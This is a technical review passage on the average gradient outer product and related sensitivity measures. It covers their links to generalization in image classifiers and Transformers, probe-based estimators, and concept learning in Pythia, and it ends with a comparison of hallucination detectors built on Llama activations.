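*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked the formula on seven small language models. With weak noise, the measured change in the output differed from the prediction by at most 0.054%. The paper also gives an example where the formula fails. If f(x) = max(x, 0) and every data point is 0, standard software assigns a slope of zero at the kink, so the trace is 0. Noise still changes the output, with a mean squared change of σ²/2.

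### Geometric complexity and the Jacobian norm

In *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) call the same quantity geometric complexity. They compute it on the training data from the logits, the class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities.

The name comes from the geometry of curves. The length of the graph of f is the integral of √(1 + f′²), which is roughly the integral of 1 + f′²/2 when slopes are small. A low mean squared slope therefore means a short graph. In *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*, Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021) trained a network with three layers of 300 units on only ten points. The network could have fit the points with a very jagged curve, but its graph ended up close to the shortest path through them.

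*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) earlier used a slightly different measure, the average of ‖J‖_F rather than its square. If ‖J‖_F is 1 at one point and 3 at another, this average is 2, whereas the trace is 5, because squaring gives steep points more weight.

Novak and colleagues also differentiated the class probabilities rather than the logits, and used test images. With two classes, converting a score into a probability p multiplies its slope by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. They report that the logit version predicted test performance less well, so their results do not automatically apply to geometric complexity.

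### Early evidence from image classifiers

Most of the evidence linking these measures to generalization dates from 2018 to 2024 and comes from image classifiers that are small by current standards. Novak and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets. Nearly all the networks they kept classified every training image correctly. Among these, networks with a lower Jacobian norm had a smaller gap between training and test performance.

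They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one choice. Networks generalized better and had lower Jacobian norms when trained with correct rather than random labels, with data augmentation rather than without it, with ReLU rather than a saturating activation, and with small batches rather than the full batch. The norm was less reliable for single images. The network misclassified most of the images with the highest norms, but some other misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. Their norms were low because the factor p(1 − p) is small whenever the network is confident, even if it is wrong.

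*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the comparison to convolutional networks. It reports that sensitivity to random input noise predicts test loss even when measured before training, which would let researchers choose between architectures with little computation.

Dherin and colleagues found similar patterns for the trace itself. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates and smaller batches lowered the trace and raised test accuracy. Stronger weight penalties also lowered the trace. For a linear model, this effect of the penalty follows directly because the trace equals the sum of the squared weights.

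They then added the trace to the training loss as a penalty, and test accuracy rose. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the penalty targets the slopes directly. However, when they varied the width of the network, test loss was a U-shaped function of the trace, so networks with a very low trace did worse than those with a moderate one.

Random labels raised the Jacobian norm in Novak's networks, whereas mixing in more wrong labels lowered the trace in Dherin's. The two studies used different measures, but their networks may also have fit the wrong labels to different degrees. Novak's networks had to reproduce every random label, which requires outputs that change steeply between neighbouring images. A network that does not fit all its wrong labels may make flatter predictions.

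Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, applied the measure to a network's last hidden representation. If the slopes of this representation are small, it cannot place images of the same class far apart. Under a mild assumption on the data, the representation's variance is at most a constant times the trace of its average gradient outer product. Dividing this bound by the squared distances between class averages bounds neural collapse, the clustering of each class around its average.

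Munn and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger weight penalties during initial training lowered the trace. The resulting representations also clustered new classes more tightly and gave higher accuracy on new tasks with only five labelled examples per class. The researchers note that the argument does not apply to language models, which usually have far more possible next tokens than hidden dimensions, so the evenly spaced class averages of neural collapse cannot form.

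### Why training might keep the trace low

Nothing in ordinary training penalises the trace, so Dherin and his co-authors looked for an indirect cause. They start from an earlier result that gradient descent with learning rate η approximately follows the gradient flow of a modified loss,

L + (η/4)‖∇_θ L‖²,

where θ contains all the weights. The extra term comes from taking steps of finite size. For one example and one output, ∇_θ L is e∇_θ f, where e is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The extra term is then (η/4)e²‖∇_θ f‖², so it discourages large gradients with respect to the weights.

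The last step connects these to gradients with respect to the input. Write the network as f(x) = g(Wx + b), and let k be the column of slopes of the output with respect to Wx + b. The derivative with respect to W is kxᵀ and the derivative with respect to b is k, so their total squared size is ‖k‖²(1 + ‖x‖²). The input gradient is Wᵀk, whose length is at most σ_max(W)‖k‖, where σ_max(W) is the largest factor by which W stretches a vector. Therefore

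‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ σ_max(W)² ‖∇_{W,b} f‖² / (1 + ‖x‖²).

The published theorem combines one such inequality for every layer. A larger learning rate should therefore push the trace down, as the experiments found.

This pressure acts only on an upper bound, which loosens as σ_max(W) grows during training. The pressure also fades as the network fits its data, because of the factor e². With batches of several examples, the modified loss contains further terms that depend on how the examples' gradients align, and the argument holds only if these terms are small or positive.

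### Concentration, scale and memorisation

Two AGOPs can have the same trace but describe very different models. Suppose one has ten eigenvalues of 1, the other has one eigenvalue of 10, and all their other eigenvalues are zero. Both traces are 10, but the Frobenius norms are √10 ≈ 3.16 and 10, respectively.

The two matrices differ in how much the response varies between perturbations. If the same small multiple of a random vector z, whose entries have variance 1, is added to every example, the mean squared response is proportional to zᵀGz. This quantity has mean tr G and variance 2‖G‖²_F, so the variance is 20 for the first matrix and 200 for the second. With the second matrix, which has a single large eigenvalue, about a quarter of random vectors produce less than a tenth of the mean response because they have only a small component along the corresponding eigenvector. This almost never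 happens with the first matrix, which has ten equal eigenvalues.

The Frobenius norm rises with total sensitivity as well as with concentration. The ratio (tr G)²/‖G‖²_F measures only concentration and gives the effective number of directions, which is 10 for the first matrix and 1 for the second.

The trace and the Frobenius norm, like the entries of G, depend on the units of the inputs. They also depend on the scale of the outputs. Doubling every logit multiplies both by 4 but leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

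A low trace does not rule out memorisation either. Sun and colleagues describe a function that is zero except for a narrow bump at each training point, as high as that point's label. Halving the bumps' width quadruples the squared slopes, but with D inputs it also divides the chance that a new example lands on a bump by about 2ᴰ. For D = 10, each halving therefore reduces the trace on new data by a factor of about 256. The function fits every training label and has almost no average sensitivity, but it predicts zero for nearly every new example. Measuring the trace on the training data would not reveal this if each bump peaks at its training point, because the slope there is zero.

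### Signal and noise in linear regression

A linear model shows exactly how sensitivity relates to error. Let the labels be βᵀx plus noise of variance σ², and let the fitted model be f(x) = bᵀx, where b is the shortest coefficient vector that minimises the squared training error. The AGOP is bbᵀ. It has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so its trace and its Frobenius norm are both ‖b‖². If the test inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the mean squared error against the true function is

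‖b − β‖² = ‖b‖² + ‖β‖² − 2b · β.

Averaging over the training noise separates each quantity into two parts:

tr G = captured signal + V

error = missed signal + V

where V = σ² Σⱼ 1/sⱼ². The captured signal is the squared length of the part of β that lies in directions the training inputs cover, and the missed signal is the rest. The sⱼ are the non-zero singular values of the table of training inputs, and a small one means that the inputs hardly vary along some direction. To fit the noise along that direction, the model needs a large coefficient. With sⱼ = 0.1, for example, that direction alone contributes 100σ² to V. The same large coefficient makes the model sensitive and wrong.

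Sun and colleagues simulated this with 128 inputs and a true coefficient vector of length 1. The table gives medians over 128 repetitions.

| Training examples | Error, no noise | Trace, no noise | Error, σ = 0.3 | Trace, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.751 | 0.249 | 0.777 | 0.270 |
| 64 | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.600 | 0.574 |
| 96 | 0.264 | 0.736 | 0.542 | 1.007 |
| 128 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 19.9 | 21.2 |
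| 160 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.361 | 1.364 |
| 256 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 1.088 |
| 512 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.030 | 1.030 |

Without noise, the trace rises as the error falls, and the two add up to 1 until the model has learned everything. With noise, both peak sharply when the number of examples equals the number of inputs. At that point the model can only just fit every label, and the smallest sⱼ is close to zero. The paper proves that the ratio of error to trace approaches 1 near this peak in large models.

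The noisy columns also show both behaviours. From 32 to 96 examples, the trace almost quadruples while the error falls, because the model captures signal faster than it amplifies noise. The trace and the error are therefore positively related only where changes in V dominate.

### A toy network that a constant beats

This peak is an example of double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as the model or the dataset grows. Sun and colleagues looked for the same link in a small nonlinear network by repeating an experiment from Anthropic. The network is trained to compress 1,000 inputs into two numbers and reconstruct the inputs from those numbers. Each input has a 1% chance of being non-zero, and every non-zero example has length 1.

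They trained it on 22 dataset sizes, from 3 to 40,000 examples, with five random starts each. They report the Frobenius norm of the AGOP rather than its trace. The last column below gives the loss of a constant predictor, which always outputs the average training example.

| Training examples | Test loss | Frobenius norm of G | Loss of constant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1026 | 2.7 | 1.3185 |
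| 100 | 1.0321 | 42.0 | 1.0023 |
| 500 | 1.5340 | 670.4 | 0.9947 |
| 1,000 | 1.0583 | 54.6 | 0.9936 |
| 5,282 | 0.9927 | 2.1 | 0.9926 |
| 40,000 | 0.9932 | 2.2 | 0.9924 |

Loss and norm both peak at a dataset size of 500, and their correlation over all 22 sizes is 0.979. Much of this correlation comes from the two sizes with by far the largest norms, 200 and 500. Without them, it is only about 0.48.

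The constant predictor has an AGOP of zero, yet it beats the network at every size from 100 examples upwards. At 40,000 examples, its loss is 0.992437, compared with 0.993247 for the network. The norm and the error both fall at large sizes, but this doesn't show that the network has learned useful features, since the network's response to the input had mostly become less harmful.

The regression result shows how a shared peak can arise, and something similar may happen when a network with two hidden values is trained to fit 500 different examples. The result does not fully explain the peak in this experiment, though, because the targets contain no noise.

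### Transformer shapes at a fixed size

In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed number of parameters between depth and width. They trained 254 Transformers with 152 shapes and 0.3 to 50 million parameters to predict the next byte of web text. They treated the input as 65,536 continuous numbers, one for each possible byte at each of 256 positions. Before differentiating, they centred the logits and divided them by their typical size, so that doubling every logit would not change the result. They again used the Frobenius norm, which they estimated with random probes.

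Across the shapes with the lowest validation loss at each of the twelve parameter budgets, the norm and the test loss had a correlation of 0.973 and ranked the models in exactly the same order. But the larger models were also trained on more data, and both size and data could lower the norm and the loss. The parameter budget alone predicted the validation loss of these models better than the norm did, with an R² of 0.988 against 0.937.

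Comparing shapes within a budget removes this problem. For each budget, the table gives the correlation between norm and test loss across the shapes, and the correlation between their ranks.

| Parameters (millions) | Correlation | Rank correlation | Layers, lowest validation loss | Layers, lowest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.707 | 0.657 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.266 | 0.378 | 3 | 16 |
| 1 | −0.188 | −0.049 | 5 | 1 |
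| 1.6 | −0.056 | −0.371 | 5 | 1 |
| 2.3 | 0.176 | −0.168 | 6 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.189 | 10 | 24 |
| 5 | 0.612 | 0.483 | 8 | 24 |
| 10 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | 0.950 | 0.929 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 0.951 | 0.835 | 24 | 12 |
| 30 | 0.963 | 0.812 | 32 | 20 |
| 50 | 0.967 | 0.900 | 40 | 48 |

At 10 million parameters and above, every correlation is at least 0.95. At 10 million, a one-layer network has a test loss of 1.359 and a norm of about 4,900, while the 20-layer network has a loss of 1.160 and a norm of about 270. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the regression mechanism, in which better-shaped networks amplify errors less.

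At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlations are slightly negative. Among the networks with 1 million parameters, the one-layer network has the lowest norm, about a seventh of the best network's, but its loss is clearly higher. It may be insensitive because it has learned less, like the regression model trained on few examples.

Even in the larger models, the norm mainly separates shallow networks from deep ones. At 20 million parameters, the eight deepest shapes have 12 to 64 layers and nearly equal losses. Among these eight, the 12-layer network has the lowest norm and the highest test loss, so the norm would be a poor way to choose between shapes that are already good. A curve fitted to the validation losses alone puts the best depth at about 15 layers for 10 million parameters and 32 for 50 million.

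The design also leaves other explanations open. Deeper networks use more computation than shallower ones with the same number of parameters, and the researchers did not tune the training settings separately for each depth. They state that showing causation would require changing error amplification while keeping the architecture fixed, or changing the architecture while keeping computation fixed.

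### Trace or Frobenius norm

Sun and colleagues report the Frobenius norm and the trace for seven network shapes with 15 million parameters, each trained once. After adjustment for logit size, the correlation with test loss was 0.906 for the Frobenius norm and 0.896 for the trace. Without the adjustment, the correlations were 0.931 and 0.923. With only seven networks, these differences are too small to show which measure correlates better with test loss.

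The trace and the norm can still rank individual networks differently. The 12-layer network had a trace of 1,148 and a norm of 141, while the 48-layer network had a trace of 566 and a norm of 163. The 12-layer network was about twice as sensitive in total, but its sensitivity was spread over about 66 effective directions, compared with 12 for the 48-layer network. The two networks had almost the same test loss.

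Small differences in the norm can also depend on the number of example texts used to measure it. With 96 texts, the norm was 132 for the 24-layer network and 127 for the 32-layer one. With 192 texts, the norms fell to 105 and 109, reversing the order.

The AGOP also depends on the choice of input coordinates. Adding the same vector to every byte's embedding and subtracting it from every position's embedding leaves all predictions unchanged but can change the AGOP. This happens because the derivatives also measure the effect of input changes that no real text can produce, such as increasing the weight of every byte at once. Excluding these input changes altered the norm by up to 26%.

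Neither the norm nor the trace fully describes how noise affects the loss. The 32-layer network had a lower norm and a lower trace than the 24-layer network, but weak input noise raised its loss about twice as much. The loss depends on both the slopes and the second derivatives of the logits, but the AGOP contains only the slopes.

### The trace during grokking

The trace can rise when a network groks, so a high trace does not always mean poor generalization. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) trained small Transformers on addition modulo 97. They mainly studied a different warning signal, which measures how poorly a simple linear model describes recent changes in the network's confidence in the correct answers. In runs with a weight decay of at least 1, both the trace and this signal were elevated while the network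 began to generalize.

The evidence is qualitative. Wang and colleagues could compute the AGOP only at sparse saved checkpoints. Only one of the 18 runs they used to compare detection methods had enough checkpoints, and it did not grok. They therefore report no detection rate for the trace and treat it as supporting evidence. Any future comparison should include the total size of the weights, which takes much less compute and separated grokking from non-grokking runs almost perfectly in another pool of 22 runs.

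A rising trace is consistent with the regression model when a network is capturing signal, because a network that has learned the rule must respond to its inputs, but growing logits would also raise the trace. Mallinar and colleagues found that penalising the trace leads to grokking, which seems to conflict with this result. The two findings are compatible if the penalty removes unnecessary sensitivity while learning the rule adds sensitivity that the network needs.

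### Separating signal, noise and scale

The trace alone does not determine a model's error, as a model with one coefficient shows. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the inputs have variance 1. Fitted slopes of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 have traces of 0.25, 1 and 2.25, and errors of 0.25, 0 and 0.25. The trace rises between the first two slopes because the model captures more signal, and between the last two because it overshoots the true slope.

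Scale is the easiest explanation to check for a difference in the trace between two models. If the difference disappears when the inputs are in the same units and the logits are divided by their typical size, it reflects scale and is not evidence of which model has learned more. Rescaling the logits also discards some information about the test loss, because overconfident logits can raise the loss without changing any predicted class.

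If a difference in trace remains, the loss on new data helps to interpret it. A higher trace with a lower loss suggests learned signal, as in the noiseless regression and perhaps during grokking. A higher trace with a higher loss suggests amplified noise or error, especially when the model can only just fit its training data. A model with a low trace should also be compared with a constant predictor. If the constant predictor does as well, the model is insensitive because it has learned little of use.

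With simulated data, one can separate signal from error by computing the AGOP of the error, f minus the true function. In the linear model above, the trace of this AGOP equals the mean squared error, so it no longer includes the signal the model has captured. For language models the true function is unknown, and Sun and colleagues did not separate signal from error in their Transformers. Their explanation for the link between shape, sensitivity and loss therefore remains a hypothesis.

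## Cheaper estimates for large models

Writing out the full AGOP is easy for a model with a few hundred inputs but impractical for a language model. The byte-level Transformers of Sun and colleagues have 65,536 input coordinates, so G has about 4.3 billion entries and takes up 17 GB when stored as 32-bit numbers. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens would have 50 million coordinates, and its matrix would take up 10 million GB.

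Calculating the slopes also takes a lot of compute. Backpropagation finds the gradient of one number per backward pass, so an exact Jacobian takes one pass per output. This is 256 passes per text for the byte models and 50,000 for the larger vocabulary.

Text is also discrete, so a researcher has to choose a continuous input to differentiate. Sun and colleagues used one coordinate for each byte at each position, so the coordinates are the same for all their models, regardless of width. However, the slopes include changes that no real text can produce. When the researchers excluded these changes, the network with the lowest norm among the seven they checked had 24 layers instead of 32.

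The alternative is to differentiate with respect to the hidden state of one token at one layer. With 2,048 hidden coordinates, the matrix takes only 17 MB. But each layer then has its own matrix, and the coordinates of one model don't correspond to those of another.

### One backward pass per example

The trace does not require the whole Jacobian. Let gₐ be the gradient of output a, and let v be a list of random signs, one per output, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The number v · f(x) is a single output, so one backward pass gives its gradient, Jᵀv. The squared length of this gradient is

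‖Jᵀv‖² = Σₐ ‖gₐ‖² + Σ vₐv_b gₐ · g_b,

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different outputs. The product of two independent signs averages to zero, so the expected value is Σₐ ‖gₐ‖², which is ‖J‖²_F. Averaging over examples then gives an unbiased estimate of tr G.

For example, suppose a model has two outputs with gradients (2, 1) and (1, 3). The exact sum of squared gradient norms is 5 + 10 = 15. If the probe's two signs agree, the estimate is ‖(3, 4)‖² = 25, and if they differ, it is ‖(1, −2)‖² = 5. These estimates average to 15, but each is off by 10.

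*FIT* (2022), a paper on measuring how sensitive models are, proves a general formula for this error. For H = JJᵀ, the table of inner products between the outputs' gradients, the variance is

2(‖H‖²_F − Σₐ Hₐₐ²).

With random signs, the variance is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of H, or 100 in the example. With normally distributed probes, it would be 2‖H‖²_F, or 350. The random-sign estimate is exact when the outputs' gradients are perpendicular. Drawing new signs for each example also lets the errors average out over the dataset, so one probe per example is often enough.

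Another option is to compute the gradients of a few randomly chosen outputs and scale up the result. In the example, doubling the squared gradient of one output gives 10 or 20, which is closer to the true value than the sign probe's estimate. But if only one of 256 outputs is sensitive to the input, this method usually misses it, whereas a sign probe gives the exact answer. Munn and colleagues estimated the trace for learned representations by sampling examples, outputs or individual Jacobian entries, and report that it stayed close to its full value.

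The same backward pass can also estimate G itself, which is practical when the matrix fits in memory. The outer product of Jᵀv with itself has the expected value Jᵀ E[vvᵀ] J, and for random signs E[vvᵀ] is the identity matrix, so averaging the outer product over examples gives an unbiased estimate of G. Other choices of v weight the outputs unequally. For instance, Katakam's running diagonal uses a v that selects the predicted class.

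### The Frobenius norm

The Frobenius norm of G depends on how much the Jacobians of different examples overlap, so the examples have to share probes. Let the probe z be a vector of random signs, one per input coordinate. The expected value of ‖Gz‖² is the trace of G², which is ‖G‖²_F. Computing Gz doesn't require forming G. For each example, a forward derivative gives Jz and a backward pass multiplies it by Jᵀ. Averaging these products over the examples gives Gz, and its squared norm is the estimate.

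Sun and colleagues used 96 examples and 96 shared probes, which took 18,432 derivative calculations per network. Exact Jacobians for the same examples would have taken 24,576 backward passes, so with only 256 outputs, the probes save mostly memory. With 50,000 outputs, the exact method would take 4.8 million passes, while the probes would still take 18,432 calculations.

The number of texts affected the error more than the number of probes did. For the two networks in which they varied the number of probes, the probes contributed a standard error of about 5%, and doubling their number changed the estimate by less than 0.2%. A small sample of texts, however, tends to make the estimated norm too large. Suppose that half of all examples have the gradient (1, 0) and half have (0, 1). Then G = diag(½, ½) and ‖G‖²_F = ½. A sample of two examples gives 1 if they are the same and ½ if they differ,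 so the average is ¾. The trace has no such bias, and in this example it is 1 in every sample.

The bias comes from pairing each example with itself, and Sun and colleagues also computed a version without these pairs. With 96 texts, this lowered the norm by 16% to 112 for the 24-layer network, and by 12% to 111 for the 32-layer network. With 192 texts, the corrected norms were lower still, at 94 and 103, so the correction removes only part of the problem.

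The researchers never formed the exact matrix, so the best check on these estimates is to compare them with a second set. They repeated the measurements on seven networks, using 64 normally distributed directions. The new traces differed from the old ones by 0.6% to 8.6%, and the new norms by 5% to 21%.

### Noise in place of derivatives

The average squared change in the output under weak input noise is approximately σ² tr G, as the previous section showed. Dividing this average by σ² estimates the trace without a backward pass. The method therefore works even for a model whose code does not support differentiation, if one can add noise to its embeddings.

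The noise must be small enough for the response to be nearly linear. Sun and colleagues compared measured changes with those predicted from the slopes along the same random directions. They both added and subtracted each direction so that some of the errors cancelled. The table gives the results for their four-layer network, for which the value predicted from the slopes is 34.3367.

| Noise scale | Squared change, divided by the squared scale | Excess over prediction |
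|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 34.3376 | 0.0008 |
| 0.005 | 34.3401 | 0.0034 |
| 0.01 | 34.3502 | 0.0135 |

Doubling the noise quadruples the excess, but the largest excess is only 0.04% of the prediction. Sampling only a few directions causes a far larger error, which accounts for the 6.5% gap between the two trace estimates for this network. Very weak noise is also a problem because it requires subtracting nearly equal numbers. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic spoiled some of the study's measurements of small changes in the loss, so the researchers repeated the experiment in 64-bit.

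### Loss gradients

Every training program already computes the gradient of the loss, which makes it a tempting substitute for the Jacobian. For a language model, the loss on one token is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gave to the correct token y. Its slope with respect to the logits is p − e_y, where p is the list of all the probabilities and e_y has a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. The loss gradient is therefore

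∇ℓ = Jᵀ(p − e_y).

This is the same backward pass as before, with v = p − e_y in place of random signs. It takes the same compute as a random probe, but v shrinks to zero as the model becomes confident in the correct answer.

In this example, a classifier has one input x and logits 3x and 0, and every example belongs to the first class. The slopes of the logits are constant, so the squared norm of their Jacobian is always 9. The last column gives a third measure that weights the outputs by the model's predicted probabilities.

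| x | Probability of correct class | Squared Jacobian of logits | Squared loss gradient | Probability-weighted sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.047 | 9 | 8.17 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 9 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 9 | 0.020 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 9 | 0.00006 | 0.022 |

The model is confident at both x = 2 and x = −1, but it is right only at x = 2. Its logits are equally sensitive to the input at both points, yet the squared loss gradient is about 150,000 times smaller at x = 2. A matrix built from loss gradients therefore mainly describes the examples that the model gets wrong.

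The same effect appears exactly in the last step of a language model. *DataDignity* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's answers to its training data, gives the gradient of the correct token's log-probability with respect to the final hidden state. It is W_y − Σ p_w W_w, where W_w is the row of the output matrix for token w. Separating out the correct token turns this into

(1 − p_y)(W_y − average of the other rows, weighted by their probabilities).

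At p_y = 0.99, the factor in front is 0.01, and its square is 0.0001. The Jacobian of the logits at this point is the output matrix itself, which is the same for every text. (The formula also removes the need for a backward pass, but only at this last layer.)

### Concept learning in Pythia

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used loss gradients to study when language models learn particular concepts. They examined 19 checkpoints (copies saved throughout training) of two open models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The 12 concepts include parts of speech, types of named entity, and token frequency.

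At each layer and checkpoint, they trained a linear probe to predict the concept from the hidden state. The probe's weights span a small subspace, which they treat as the place where the model represents the concept. They then computed the average outer product of the loss gradients at that layer, using 1,000 passages from Wikipedia with up to eight token positions each. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the concept's subspace, the share of loss sensitivity inside it is

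tr(UᵀGU) / tr G,

where G is now the loss-gradient matrix. A random subspace with k of the d dimensions would have an expected share of k/d. Wang and colleagues take the base-2 logarithm of the actual share divided by this expected share. If 10 of 1,000 directions contain 8% of the sensitivity, the score is log₂(0.08/0.01) = 3.

A probe can also succeed by memorising words, so control probes were trained on random labels, with every occurrence of a word given the same label. Subtracting the control probe's score from the concept probe's score gives the "Concept Energy". A value of 2 means that the concept's share, relative to chance, is four times that of the control.

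Concept Energy was positive in 90% of the measurements on Pythia-1B from step 64 onwards, and in 87% on Pythia-410M. Before then it was positive in just over half. The researchers mainly asked whether it peaks before the concept becomes easy to decode, which they date by the steepest rise in the probe's accuracy over its control. The answer depends heavily on which moment represents Concept Energy. The table shows how many concepts had that moment before, at the same time as, or after the steepest rise.

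| Moment chosen | Pythia-410M: before / together / after | Pythia-1B: before / together / after |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total accumulated | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The study's main result uses the first peak, which can never come later than the highest one. This choice makes sense for finding when the loss first concentrates on a concept, but the evidence for a general order of events is weaker than it looks from the 11 out of 12 figure. About 45% of the layer-by-layer curves have more than one peak.

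For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M, Concept Energy peaked at about step 357 and decodability rose fastest at step 297, close enough that the researchers counted them as simultaneous. The model's accuracy on grammatical sentence pairs rose fastest later, at about step 1,414. In a separate test of word statistics, Concept Energy first peaked before the model's predictions most resembled simple frequency tables, in all six comparisons.

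The measure was fairly stable in checks on Pythia-410M. Using only 4 of the 15 part-of-speech directions gave curves of nearly the same shape. Training the part-of-speech probes on as little as 1/64 of the data changed the peak Concept Energy by at most 14%, while the score without the control subtraction rose by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1. The two events remained simultaneous when the probes for Concept Energy and decodability were trained on separate halves of the data, as in the main part-of-speech analysis.

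None of these checks replaced the loss gradients with output gradients, although estimating output gradients with random signs would have taken the same amount of compute. The difference could matter for curves that rise and then fall. Suppose that half of the token positions depend on direction A and half on direction B, with equal slopes, and that the model's error is 0.5 at all of them. Each direction has half of the loss sensitivity. If the model learns A and its error drops to 0.05 at the positions that depend on A, A's share falls to 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.5²), or about 1%, even though the output responds to A as much as before. A decline in Concept Energy may therefore mean that the model has finished learning a concept rather than stopped using it. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the measure as evidence that a model uses a concept.

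### Weighting by the model's own probabilities

A logit can be very sensitive without affecting the predictions, for example if its token has a probability of one in a billion. The matrix JᵀFJ, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, accounts for this. With two classes, it multiplies the squared slope of the difference between their logits by p(1 − p), as in the last column of the classifier table. For a small change δ in the hidden state, ½ δᵀJᵀFJδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

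The estimate again takes one backward pass, using a token sampled from the model's own predictions as the correct answer. If v is the resulting loss gradient, the expected value of vvᵀ over such samples is exactly F. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) used this method for gradients with respect to the weights, with 10,000 contexts and 50 sampled tokens for each. If a model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the next token, real tokens can replace sampled ones, because the matrix of loss gradients then has the same expected value as the probability-weighted matrix.

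Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, tested the approximation by disturbing the hidden states of several language models. It predicted the KL divergence well for moderate disturbances. It predicted changes in the loss on the real next token much less accurately than the ordinary loss gradient did, because that loss changes in proportion to a small disturbance, while the approximation contains only the square of the disturbance. At almost every layer, disturbances along the matrix's top eigenvectors changed the models' predictions by orders of magnitude more than disturbances of equal size at right angles to them.

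The weighting changes the size of the trace far more than it changes comparisons between models. In the seven Transformers that Sun and colleagues examined, the weighted trace was about a thousandth of the trace for the logits, but the networks ranked in the same order by either measure. The correlation between the trace and the measured KL divergence was 0.997. These networks all had 15 million parameters and the same training data, so the agreement may not extend to models that differ greatly in confidence.

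Either trace is a sum over input coordinates, so adding up each token's coordinates separately can show which tokens matter. Mudarisov and colleagues use the weighted version to decide which tokens a model can skip. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, split squared input gradients by position to study why language models often make poor use of the middle of a long text. They show that neither one-way attention nor the connections that carry inputs past a layer are enough alone to cause this pattern. Their experiments are small simulations, so it is unclear how well the measure explains the behaviour of full-sized models.

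### Weights without data

The substitute that needs the least computation is the NFM, WᵀW, which takes one matrix multiplication and no data. For the output matrix of a language model, the NFM equals the AGOP exactly. The logits are Wh, where h is the input hidden state, so their Jacobian with respect to h is always W and the AGOP is WᵀW.

At any earlier layer, the substitution relies on the neural feature ansatz, which fails even for some networks that fit their data perfectly. The Shakespeare model in the section on correlations gives a particular reason to doubt the substitution in Transformers, since the AGOP matched the model's full weights less well than it matched the changes made during training.

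Even where the ansatz holds, the two matrices are only proportional, possibly after raising one to a power, so the NFM does not give the size of the AGOP's trace. Doubling the incoming weights of a ReLU layer without biases and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function and the AGOP at that layer's input unchanged, but makes the NFM four times as large. The NFM may still suggest which directions matter within a layer, but comparing its trace between models is unreliable.

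### A small model fitted to the activations

A researcher who wants to know where a language model represents one concept can avoid differentiating the language model altogether. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, fit recursive feature machines to a model's activations instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect prompts with labels for the concept, such as "contains a hallucination" or "does not", and record the activations of the last token at every layer.
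2. Fit an RFM at each layer to predict the label from the activations.
3. Take the top eigenvectors of each RFM's AGOP and project the activations onto them.
4. Combine the projections from all layers and train a final predictor on them.

The language model only needs to run forward passes, and as few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough. However, the AGOP is computed for the RFM, so it shows which changes in the activations would alter the RFM's prediction of the label. Those changes won't necessarily alter what the language model writes.

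The table gives the accuracy of several detectors on four tests of hallucination, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. In HaluEval-Wild, the detector must identify which of six kinds of question likely to cause hallucinations a user has asked. In the other three tests, it must decide whether a text contains a hallucination.

| Method | HaluEval | HaluEval, general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
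| RFM at each layer, combined by RFM | 93.8% | 83.7% | 68.4% | 64.5% |
| RFM at each layer, combined by linear regression | 93.7% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 63.7% |
| Linear regression for both steps | 92.9% | 84.0% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
| Logistic regression for both steps | 93.5% | 81.8% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| RFM, best single layer | 91.6% | 82.0% | 63.9% | 70.2% |
| Linear regression, best single layer | 92.0% | 78.6% | 62.6% | 68.6% |
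| Asking Llama directly | 60.0% | 76.8% | 54.3% | 39.9% |

The best method in every column includes an RFM, but it beats the best purely linear method by only 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points. The margins of error on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild are about 4 to 6 points, so the RFM's advantage on those two could be due to chance. Reading the activations helped much more than the choice of probe did. It also beat asking GPT-4o, which scored 65.2% on HaluEval and 66.9% on FAVA, though much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o.

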